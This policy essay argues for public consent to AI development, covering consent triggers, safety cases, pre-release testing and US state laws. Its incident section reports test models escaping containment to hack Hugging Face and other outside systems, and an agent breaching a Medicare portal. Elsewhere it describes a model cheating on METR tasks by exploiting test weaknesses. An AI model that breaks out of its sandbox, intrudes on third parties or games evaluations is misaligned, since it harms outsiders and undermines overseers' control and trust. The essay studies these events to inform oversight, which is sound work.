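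This is a serious procedure, and requiring no vetoes is stricter than requiring a majority. But the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants the model, at about the same level. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

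Outsiders have since gained some access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments would complement its safety cases. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under these terms, the assessors can examine OpenAI's work and publish findings, but they cannot stop a training run.

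A safety case helps with prior consent mainly because it produces a dated decision, like the first permit for the wind farm in Oaxaca. If a company follows OpenAI's procedure, named executives approve a named run on a particular day, on the basis of a written argument. A legislature could require consent before that day. The best time would be after the colleague has written the dissent and before the executives decide, because people could then read both the case for the run and the objections of somebody who understands it.

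A developer that must finish a safety case before continuing a training run may finish it when the run is already under way. Consent obtained then would be late by the ordinary FPIC formula, so the requirement would have to drop the word "continuing". 卜 reports that the requirement also covers starting a run, which would solve the problem.

People might also want to vote on more than safety. An executive can decide that a run is acceptably safe without considering whether anyone wants the result, and somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as one "that society must answer". But the two principles it proposes are meant to shape standards that AI developers would set together.

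A body of citizens voting on a safety case would need to see much of what the assessors see, including security weaknesses too sensitive to publish. It would probably have to accept restrictions like those on Apollo, which cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The body could cast an informed vote but could not always explain it publicly.

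## Scale-ups: setting a trigger when capability rises in small steps

A large training run has a start date that could serve as a trigger for consent, but much of the progress in AI comes in smaller steps, such as another round of post-training or a new tool. Each step is a scale-up if the developer means it to make the system more capable. Developers take too many of these steps for anyone to vote on them all. A rule that covers only large scale-ups may never apply, because all the progress may come from small ones.

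A workable rule needs a trigger, meaning a measurable condition that makes a new consent necessary, and a baseline, meaning the point from which change is measured. The choice of baseline can determine whether a developer ever has to ask for consent.

### A thousand steps too small to feel

The philosopher Warren Quinn described the underlying problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). He imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. The man cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can tell distant ones apart, and the highest are excruciating. Once a week he may compare the settings and then either stay where he is or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move back down.

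Each week, moving up a setting looks sensible because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After about 19 years of this, he will have $10 million and be in agony, and he would happily return the money to get back to 0. So although he prefers each setting to the one below it, he prefers the lowest to the highest.

Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer. His example, reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), was people who like to eat but also care about their appearance. One more bite never makes them look fatter, but very many bites do.

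Quinn was writing about one person's choices, so applying his puzzle to AI is an analogy. It fits in that an upgrade usually makes a model a little more useful, and hardly anyone can point to the danger it adds. But the self-torturer collects the money himself, whereas an AI company gets most of the benefit of an upgrade while other people bear much of the risk. Several companies are also upgrading their models at the same time. *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) discusses Quinn's puzzle alongside better-known cases in which many people each suffer a tiny or imperceptible harm from an act. A company in a crowded industry can truthfully say that its own latest upgrade made no noticeable difference to anyone.

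### Deciding in advance where to stop

Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and stick to it. Suppose he chooses setting 250. When he gets there, he will be tempted to go on, because one more step will still be painless and pay $10,000. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers this kind of answer by asking when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. That seems the right question, because the man learns nothing at 250 that he did not know when he made the plan. If only new information can justify moving a stopping point, he has no justification for going past 250. White nevertheless finds this kind of answer incomplete.

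Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the AI company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. The October 2024 version of its policy allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without them, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding only a little risk. The self-torturer reasons in much the same way. A stopping point is weak if a party that is paid to continue can move it, which is a reason to give control of the trigger to the people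 whose consent is at stake.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offer a different answer, based on what they call vague projects, which a person does not complete at any definite moment. Writing a book is one. No single idle afternoon ruins the book, but a writer who is idle every afternoon will never finish it. Living a life without too much pain is another. On their account, the self-torturer has to stop somewhere to achieve that aim, but there need be no particular setting at which he must stop, so he can go wrong over the whole series without going wrong at any single step.

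If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, people who refuse a scale-up do not have to prove to the developer that it is the dangerous one, and such proof may not exist.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their account fails even for the self-torturer and does not extend to most vague projects. He asks whether such projects are just examples of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, but removing all of them does. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that the aims in question are graded rather than vague. On that view, more pain is always worse, even when the increase is too small to notice, so some of the steps are bad trades.

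Invented numbers can illustrate what the graded view implies. Suppose each payment is worth 1 to the man, and the pain at setting *n* is as bad as *n*²/500. At setting 250 he has gained 250 and suffers 125, so he is 125 better off than at the start, which is the most he can achieve. Each further step leaves him a little worse off. At setting 500 the gain and the pain cancel out, and at setting 1,000 he is 1,000 worse off than at the start. He feels nothing at 250 or 500 that distinguishes them from the settings around them.

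If the harm is graded like this, a trigger has a best position that good enough measurements could find. If the aim is vague, any position within a reasonable range will do. Either way, deciding one step at a time is a bad method. Someone writing a consent rule for AI does not need to settle which view is right, since nobody can measure the risks of AI well enough to find the best position.

### Irish bogs and the rule against project splitting

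Environmental lawyers call a version of this problem project splitting, which means dividing one large project into parts that each fall below the size at which approval is needed. The leading EU authority is the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in Case C-392/96, which the European Commission brought against Ireland. EU law required an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, but Ireland exempted certain kinds of project below a set size, such as 50 hectares for peat extraction.

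The Commission won. According to edie, an environmental news service, the European Court of Justice objected that a limit based on size alone doesn't account for a project's nature and location, since even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. The Court also held that developers must not be able to get around the law by splitting projects. If a size limit doesn't account for cumulative effects, every project of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects.

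No peat extraction project in Ireland had gone through an assessment, although machines had turned small-scale digging into an industry that was steadily destroying valuable bogs. In forestry, several developers could plant next to one another, each staying under the limit, and nobody would assess the planting as a whole.

Like *Wells*, the case is about assessments, so applying it to consent is again an analogy. It suggests counting the total change since the last approval, whether or not anyone split the project deliberately. AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to improve their models every few weeks, and a rule based only on the latest improvement would exempt nearly all of these improvements. The forestry example suggests that the count should also include changes made by different companies.

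### Five points on a capability index

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 on its release in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 in December 2024. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The record therefore rose by about 23 points in 21 months. (Another Epoch page gives Astra 167, which would make it about 24.)

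Suppose a legislature had decided at the end of 2024 that a rise of 5 points needs consent. It could have written this in two ways:

- Under a step rule, a developer needs consent if its model beats the previous record by 5 points.
- Under a cumulative rule, a developer needs consent if its model scores 5 points above the last model that people consented to.

Under the step rule, nobody would have had to ask for consent after o1. The largest step since then was 2.95 points, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 Pro in November 2025. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day, and even counted as one step, they added only 3.4 points.

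Under the cumulative rule, with o1 as the starting baseline and everybody agreeing each time, four models would have needed consent.

| Model | Release | Score | Score at which consent was due | Lead over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | 148.0 | 147.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 153.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 158.4 | 0.7 |
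| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | 164 | 163.6 | About 2 |

GPT-5.5 would need the public's consent, although it beat the record by only 0.7 points, because it completed the 5-point rise that triggers a new decision. OpenAI might complain that bigger steps had not needed consent, but the public would be deciding about everything that had changed since it last agreed.

The rule works only if the baseline is the last model that people consented to, not the last model that exists. Otherwise a developer could raise the baseline for the next model by releasing one without consent. If people had refused o3-pro, for example, the baseline would have stayed at o1, and the next model above 147.7 would also have needed consent.

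The consent also has to specify which system it covers. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, and if people had consented to that version in April, the next consent would have been due at 166.3. Fable 5.1 would not have needed new consent, and Astra might have, depending on whose figure for it is right. A model's settings matter too. In November 2026 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65, on a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. But thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62.

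A legislature would also have to choose between one baseline for the whole industry and a separate one for each company. If each company's baseline had started from its best model when o1 came out, OpenAI would have needed consent three times by June 2026, Google twice and Anthropic four times, for a total of nine, compared with three under the common baseline. One of the nine would have been for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have passed the trigger by 0.02 points.

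A common baseline makes sense if people mainly care whether an ability exists in the world, because a company that catches up adds little. Separate baselines make sense if people care who has the ability, since they might trust one company but not another with a model that can write computer viruses. If many developers are cautious and a few are reckless, who has an ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it exists, but nine votes in 18 months would be a lot to ask of a whole population.

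### Asking before there is a score

All these scores came too late to be directly useful, because Epoch calculates them from tests of finished models, usually after release, and prior consent has to be obtained before the scale-up.

The scores also change over time. Epoch refits the index as it adds models and tests, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistical method. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.4 points in one of Epoch's tables and 154.0 in another. The first three models in the table above crossed the line by less than half a point, and Epoch's confidence interval for o3-pro runs from 145.4 to 155.2, so small revisions could have moved the consent requirement to a neighbouring model. The last row is even less reliable, because it compares a rounded score from a later edition with a baseline from an earlier one. A legislature could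 avoid most of these problems by fixing one edition of the index for each consent and scoring both the old and the new model on it.

The rule could deal with the timing only by using forecasts. A developer would predict the planned system's score and ask for consent if the prediction came close enough to the line. How close depends on how good the forecasts are. Suppose they are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 points. To catch 95% of the models that will score exactly on the line, the rule needs a margin of 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 points. The developer would then have to ask whenever it predicted a rise of at least 1.7 points, instead of 5.

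Epoch AI has found that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises 5 points in a little over four months and 1.7 points in about six weeks. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the developer would have to ask after a predicted rise of 3.4 points, about every three months. Six weeks is probably too short for most communities to decide anything, so this kind of rule is practical only if developers can forecast fairly well.

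A regulator could give developers a reason to forecast accurately by recording their forecasts, comparing them with the eventual scores, and setting each developer's margin accordingly. A company that kept predicting too low would get a wider margin and have to ask for consent more often. This would partly counter the temptation to underestimate, though a company that expected to need consent only once might still think a single low forecast was worth it.

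The pace of progress can also change. According to Epoch AI, the record score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Models that do not reason step by step have improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a margin of 5 points would last ten months. With a fixed margin, people would have to decide more often when progress speeds up. That seems right in principle, since more is changing, but they would have less time to consider each decision.

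### What else could serve as a trigger

A general score is one of several possible triggers, and each of the others has its own weakness.

| Trigger | When the developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Before the scale-up | Better methods raise ability without more compute |
| Score on a general index | As a forecast beforehand, for certain only afterwards | A large gain in one field may barely move the average |
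| Dangerous-capability level | After testing a model that already exists | There are few levels, and the company judges whether it has reached them |
| AI's share of AI research | Continuously, while the work goes on | Companies measure it themselves, by their own definitions |

Dangerous-capability levels are the trigger closest to what people fear. Companies define these levels in their safety frameworks as the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. None of these frameworks requires the public's consent, but a legislature could use the same levels to decide when consent is needed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "High" in a field such as cybersecurity if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before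 release.

OpenAI calls Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and places it at the Critical level. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model for cyber work. On Epoch's index the two were only 4 points apart. The cumulative rule would have required consent for Fable 5.1 on 1 September but not, two days later, for Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. Lee's breakdown shows that a model with one overall score can have uneven abilities. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A legislature could apply the cumulative rule separately to each field, with a smaller margin in the dangerous ones.

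The levels are also far apart. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity, as a precaution. Epoch's record rose by about 10 points between that model and Astra, and the framework has no level in between at which anyone might have asked the public. The tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. Astra's ExploitBench score is already perfect, so the next model cannot score higher, however much better it is at breaking into computers.

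AI's share of AI research matters because, if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, progress may speed up, and a developer could pass several thresholds while people are still deciding about the first. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A trigger set at 10% would have gone off between those months.

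The figure depends heavily on what is counted. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May. A 50% trigger would therefore have gone off months ago if it measured the share of code written by AI, but would not yet have gone off if it measured the share of work led by AI. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work, so the models being measured helped produce the result. Still, this is the only one of the four triggers that gives warning about the speed of later steps, and an outside auditor with access to the company's records could probably make it much more reliable.

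OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a Critical level for AI that improves itself. A company reaches it, for example, if it makes leaps like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks each, a fifth of the time that leap took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI rightly describes this as a lagging indicator. At that speed, a company would make three such leaps in three months before the trigger went off.

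It may be sensible to require consent as soon as any of the four triggers is met. That would cause more false alarms, but the weaknesses in the table differ enough that a scale-up that escapes one trigger has a fair chance of setting off another. A developer would also find it harder to stay under all four than under any one.

### Three readings for one model

Any trigger that relies on tests depends on someone being able to interpret the results. METR, one of the outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. This would be an attractive trigger for a public vote, because most people find a day's work easier to understand than 5 points on an index.

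In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. Scoring these attempts as failures must give the lowest figure, and scoring them as successes must give the highest, which is about 24 times as large. Whether a rule requiring consent at 24 hours applied to Sol would therefore have depended on a scoring choice that few voters would know about. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

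It is hard to say which figure is right. A model that cheats has shown that it can get around a restriction, though it hasn't shown that it can do the task. People deciding about consent would surely want to know about that ability, so for their purposes, counting cheating as plain failure seems the worst option.

The rule should at least say in advance how to score cheating, because once the results are in, everyone will know which scoring method favors them. It should also say what happens when assessors cannot get a reliable result. If no consent is due when results are unclear, developers benefit from building systems that are hard to test. A safer default is to require consent unless a competent assessor can show that the system is below the threshold. This would sometimes require a vote on a harmless model because the tests were bad, but it would also give developers a good reason to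 pay for better tests.

### Sudden jumps

Some people doubt that capability rises in small steps, and the index example supports them more than it first appears to, because it starts just after two large jumps. In June 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini raised it to 136.6 in September, and o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. Both steps exceeded 6 points, so the step rule would have required consent twice in late 2024 and not again through September 2026.

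More recent results suggest jumps in particular abilities. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, calling Astra a "step change". When ARC Prize launched its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. Astra scored 99.9% on a set-up that used features designed by OpenAI. Kamradt's description is fair for this test, but on Epoch's index Astra gained only about 2 points on the previous record. An average can rise smoothly while some of the abilities it covers jump, and people are likely to care about the abilities.

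The cumulative rule also handles jumps, because it catches every case that the step rule would. The baseline is the last model that people consented to, which can never score higher than the current record, so any model that beats the record by 5 points is also at least 5 points above the baseline. The rule's weakness is that developers have to forecast a model's score before building it. A developer that extended the trend of early 2024 would not have predicted o1-mini's score, and would have had no reason to ask for consent first.

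Trend forecasts are least reliable when a developer changes its training method. The jumps of late 2024 came with the first models OpenAI trained to reason step by step. A consent rule could therefore treat the first large-scale use of a new training method as a trigger, whatever score the developer predicts. Someone would have to decide which methods count as new, and companies closely guard their methods, so the rule would need inspectors the companies trust with secrets.

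Jumps also affect how far below the danger level the trigger should be set. If a model became dangerous at a score of *D*, and no single step could exceed *J* points, consent would be required for any model that scored within *J* points of *D*. A margin of 4 points would be enough if the small steps since o1 were a reliable guide, but it should be at least 7 given the jumps of 2024. Nobody knows *D*, and future jumps could be larger than any so far.

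### Why five points and not four

Any number a legislature picks will be arbitrary, because nothing special happens to a model at 5 points above the baseline, just as nothing special happens to the self-torturer at setting 250. A developer whose model lands at 5.1 will ask why it must wait when a rival at 4.9 need not, and the difference between the two models alone does not justify treating them differently.

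A fixed voting age is useful even though hardly anyone thinks people become wise on their eighteenth birthday. It is easy to check, and it spares officials from judging each person's wisdom, which they would do badly and perhaps unfairly. A fixed trigger for consent has a similar advantage. Without one, developers and the public would have to argue over every scale-up, and the developer could always say that the latest one was small.

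The size of the margin also matters less than the choice between a cumulative and a step rule. In the 21 months from o1 to Astra, a cumulative rule with a margin of 5 points would require consent four times. A margin of 6 would require it three times, and a margin of 10 twice. A margin of 4 would require it four or five times, depending on how Epoch rounded its latest scores. The choice between 4 and 6 is a matter of convenience, but a step rule would not require consent at all in that period.

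Companies would aim to stay just below the line, but the cumulative baseline limits what they gain by doing so. A model 4.9 points above the baseline needs no consent, but almost any improvement on it does. Under a step rule, which compares each model only with the one before it, a company could keep adding 4.9 points indefinitely without needing consent.

A more serious drawback is that people may assume everything below the line is safe. The Irish case shows that a small project in the wrong place can do a great deal of harm. Similarly, a model that gains 2 points overall may have gained all of them in designing viruses. The people whose consent is at stake should therefore be able to call for a decision below the line, for instance by petition or at the request of an independent assessor. They should also have a say in choosing the margin, before the developer has a particular model to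 defend.

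## Consent before internal use and before release

A legislature that distrusts forecasts could require consent only when a model is finished, just before its release. Most product rules work this way. A medicines regulator must approve a drug before pharmacies may sell it, and an aviation authority must certify an aircraft before airlines may carry passengers in it. The EU's AI Act largely follows this pattern, since it exempts most research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market.

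Release has advantages as a consent point. People asked then would know more than at any earlier stage, because assessors can test the model and the company can describe what it does instead of predicting it. Release also has a date that outsiders can see, and a company releases far fewer models than it trains.

Rules that apply only once a product is sold are based on the assumption that it has not affected bystanders before then. Medicine is a partial exception, because people take new drugs in trials years before pharmacies sell them, but a separate law requires each volunteer's consent. In 2026, AI models under test or in internal use got into the systems of outside organisations that had not consented.

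### Outsiders reached before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

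Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own models were responsible and announced this the next day. In an update to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on other online services.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw a model get onto the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Most of what outsiders know about those earlier weeks comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026),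 OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems in about an hour, including one at a security company it had not targeted.

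Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. When it contacted the organisations on 27 July, the two it reached had not noticed anything.

In the third case, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The news reached the prime minister's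 office nine days later.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable". The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

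### What the incidents show about release

A rule requiring consent only before release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The other incidents also happened during testing or internal use, which such a rule would not cover.

The risk of a model breaking into infrastructure may be higher during internal testing than after release. Companies switch off some safeguards during hacking tests to measure everything the model can do. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during such a test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

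The Aarhus Convention's late deadline for genetically modified organisms makes sense only if laboratories can contain them. After the summer of 2026, an AI company can hardly ask the public to accept without proof that it can contain its models.

The incidents are weaker evidence for broader claims. The known damage was modest, and Anthropic's six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so the rate is a poor guide to how often other companies' tests go wrong. Breaking into computers without the owner's permission is already illegal, so Hugging Face had grounds for complaint without a new right of consent.

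A public vote might not have prevented the attack either. If OpenAI had asked the public in June to consent to its tests, its leaders would probably have said, and believed, that the environment was isolated. But a team inside the company had already seen evidence that it was not. Preparing an honest request for consent might have forced someone to ask that team, which may be the most useful thing a consent rule could have done.

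### Asking before a laboratory starts work

Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a precedent for asking the public before risky work begins inside a laboratory. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. The city council halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents, none of whom did such research, examined the plans. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the work with safeguards stricter than the federal ones, and the council made the board's safeguards law.

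The Cambridge board's members learned enough in a few months to set workable conditions, and the experiments did not go ahead until they had finished. So ordinary people can make an informed decision about laboratory work before there is a product or any results to judge. This was easier in Cambridge, though, because the people most at risk from a biology laboratory live near it. The organisations at risk from an AI model could be anywhere with an internet connection, and nobody could have known in advance that they would include Hugging Face or Medicare. Consent before internal use would therefore have to come from a body that acts for the public.

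That body could not vote on every model, because OpenAI began training several research models in May and June alone. The body could instead agree to a company's testing programme on certain conditions, such as isolation that outsiders have checked, constant monitoring, and a deadline for notifying anyone affected by the models.

One objection to any rule of this kind is that companies need to test a model to find out what people would be consenting to. Requiring consent before testing would leave people with less information and slow safety research. A compromise that allowed testing without consent, but required consent before staff used the model for ordinary work, including work on its successor, would not cover the activity that caused the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents, which all happened during tests.

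It might be better to base the consent requirement on whether a model can affect anything outside the company. Developers could test freely on machines with no outside connection, but would need consent before connecting a model above a chosen level of ability, whether for a test or for work. The rule would need a strict definition of "connection", since OpenAI regarded its test environment as highly isolated although it had an indirect link to the internet. The rule would also make some tests less realistic. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the added realism of testing with internet access against the risks, and a consent rule would let outsiders take part.

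### Three state laws

No general federal law in the United States governs these stages, but three states have passed laws on the most powerful models. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

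| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties a year later |
| Before developing a model | No registration | Company registers | Company registers |
| During internal use | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| At release | Public report, no later than the release itself | Same | Same |
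| After a critical safety incident | Report to the state within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Public agreement | Not required | Not required | Not required |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model, so the public may get no advance notice. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), by contrast, requires consent "sufficiently in advance".

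The law defines deployment as giving a third party access to a model for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so internal use does not count. It does require large developers to describe how they review the risks when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the public would normally not see them. Still, the law treats extensive internal use as a decision that a company makes, and a consent rule could require agreement before that decision.

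New York weakened its RAISE Act after the governor signed it. The version signed in December 2025 required developers to test a model for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before deployment, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An amendment replaced this requirement with rules close to California's; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the amendment to 27 March 2026.

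The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has one provision that looks like a permit requirement. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the provision covers development as well as release, it applies earlier than almost any other rule on AI. But the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. It need not mention any particular model, and the provision gives officials no grounds for refusing a company because of what it plans to build. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the provision applies to.

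In New York, a company needs the state office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. This is probably the only matter related to internal use that the law lets anyone outside the company veto.

The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first state law to do so, and the audits start in 2028. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and requires the company to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including whether it has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. The auditor cannot delay a release, and a company could pass every audit while releasing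 models that most people would have refused.

It is doubtful whether these laws would have required the companies to report the 2026 incidents. Under all three, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the deception clause, but the Medicare breach probably would not. Even where the laws apply, they only require the company to tell the state, and other rules determine whether it must tell the victim.

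### Passing a test before release

Federal policy is moving towards checks before release, but these are still voluntary. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which companies may give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. In July Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities before release. Under his proposal, models would eventually have to pass these tests before deployment in the United States.

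Hassabis's proposal would create the dated authorisation that most AI releases lack, and a legislature could require public consent before it is granted. But a pass alone would settle only the question of safety, as an approved safety case does. Stanger similarly argues that a model could pass every test and still leave the public without a say in the system around it.

She also distrusts overseers that an industry creates for itself. Facebook funded an Oversight Board with more than $200 million, but Mark Zuckerberg did not consult it before he rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025. This is a strong objection to a voluntary body, but it would be weaker if Congress made the test compulsory and chose the testers, because companies could not drop an overseer they found inconvenient.

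A consent rule would also have to define release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the general public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one company made the decision alone. If consent were required only before general release, a company could supply its model to banks, armies and governments for years without obtaining consent. California's definition avoids this problem because giving a single outside customer access counts as deployment.

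### The case for letting people use it first

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models early is that people learn what they think of AI by using it. Its policy of iterative deployment means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems instead of perfecting one in private. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition lets people "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" and collectively "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low".

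The argument for releasing models before seeking consent is serious, especially for anyone who cares about informed consent. Voters asked in 2021 whether a company could release a program that predicts the next word would have learned almost nothing about ChatGPT from the question. A few weeks of using it taught them more than any official leaflet could have. Release also exposes faults that a company's own tests miss. If companies didn't release their models, they might keep building stronger ones without the public knowing, just as outsiders learned of OpenAI's research model only after it had attacked another company.

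The argument depends on the stakes being low, as Altman concedes. Trying a weak model is a reasonable way to decide about a slightly stronger one, but it is a poor guide to a model with abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI now expects such abilities but cannot say what they will be. Iterative deployment therefore supports late consent much more strongly for small steps than for superintelligence.

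Use also differs from consent, because people may use something they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what it would take to get them to leave TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave together. Treating their use of TikTok as approval would therefore have been a mistake. AI may put people in a similar position, as when a job applicant who dislikes chatbots uses one because other applicants do.

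People who never use AI are affected too. An illustrator can lose commissions to it, and a fraudster can use it to imitate a pensioner's grandchild on the phone. Hugging Face and the Australian government were affected by models they had never agreed to use. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by the technology should have "a significant say in how AI develops further". By that standard, the reactions of OpenAI's customers alone are not enough.

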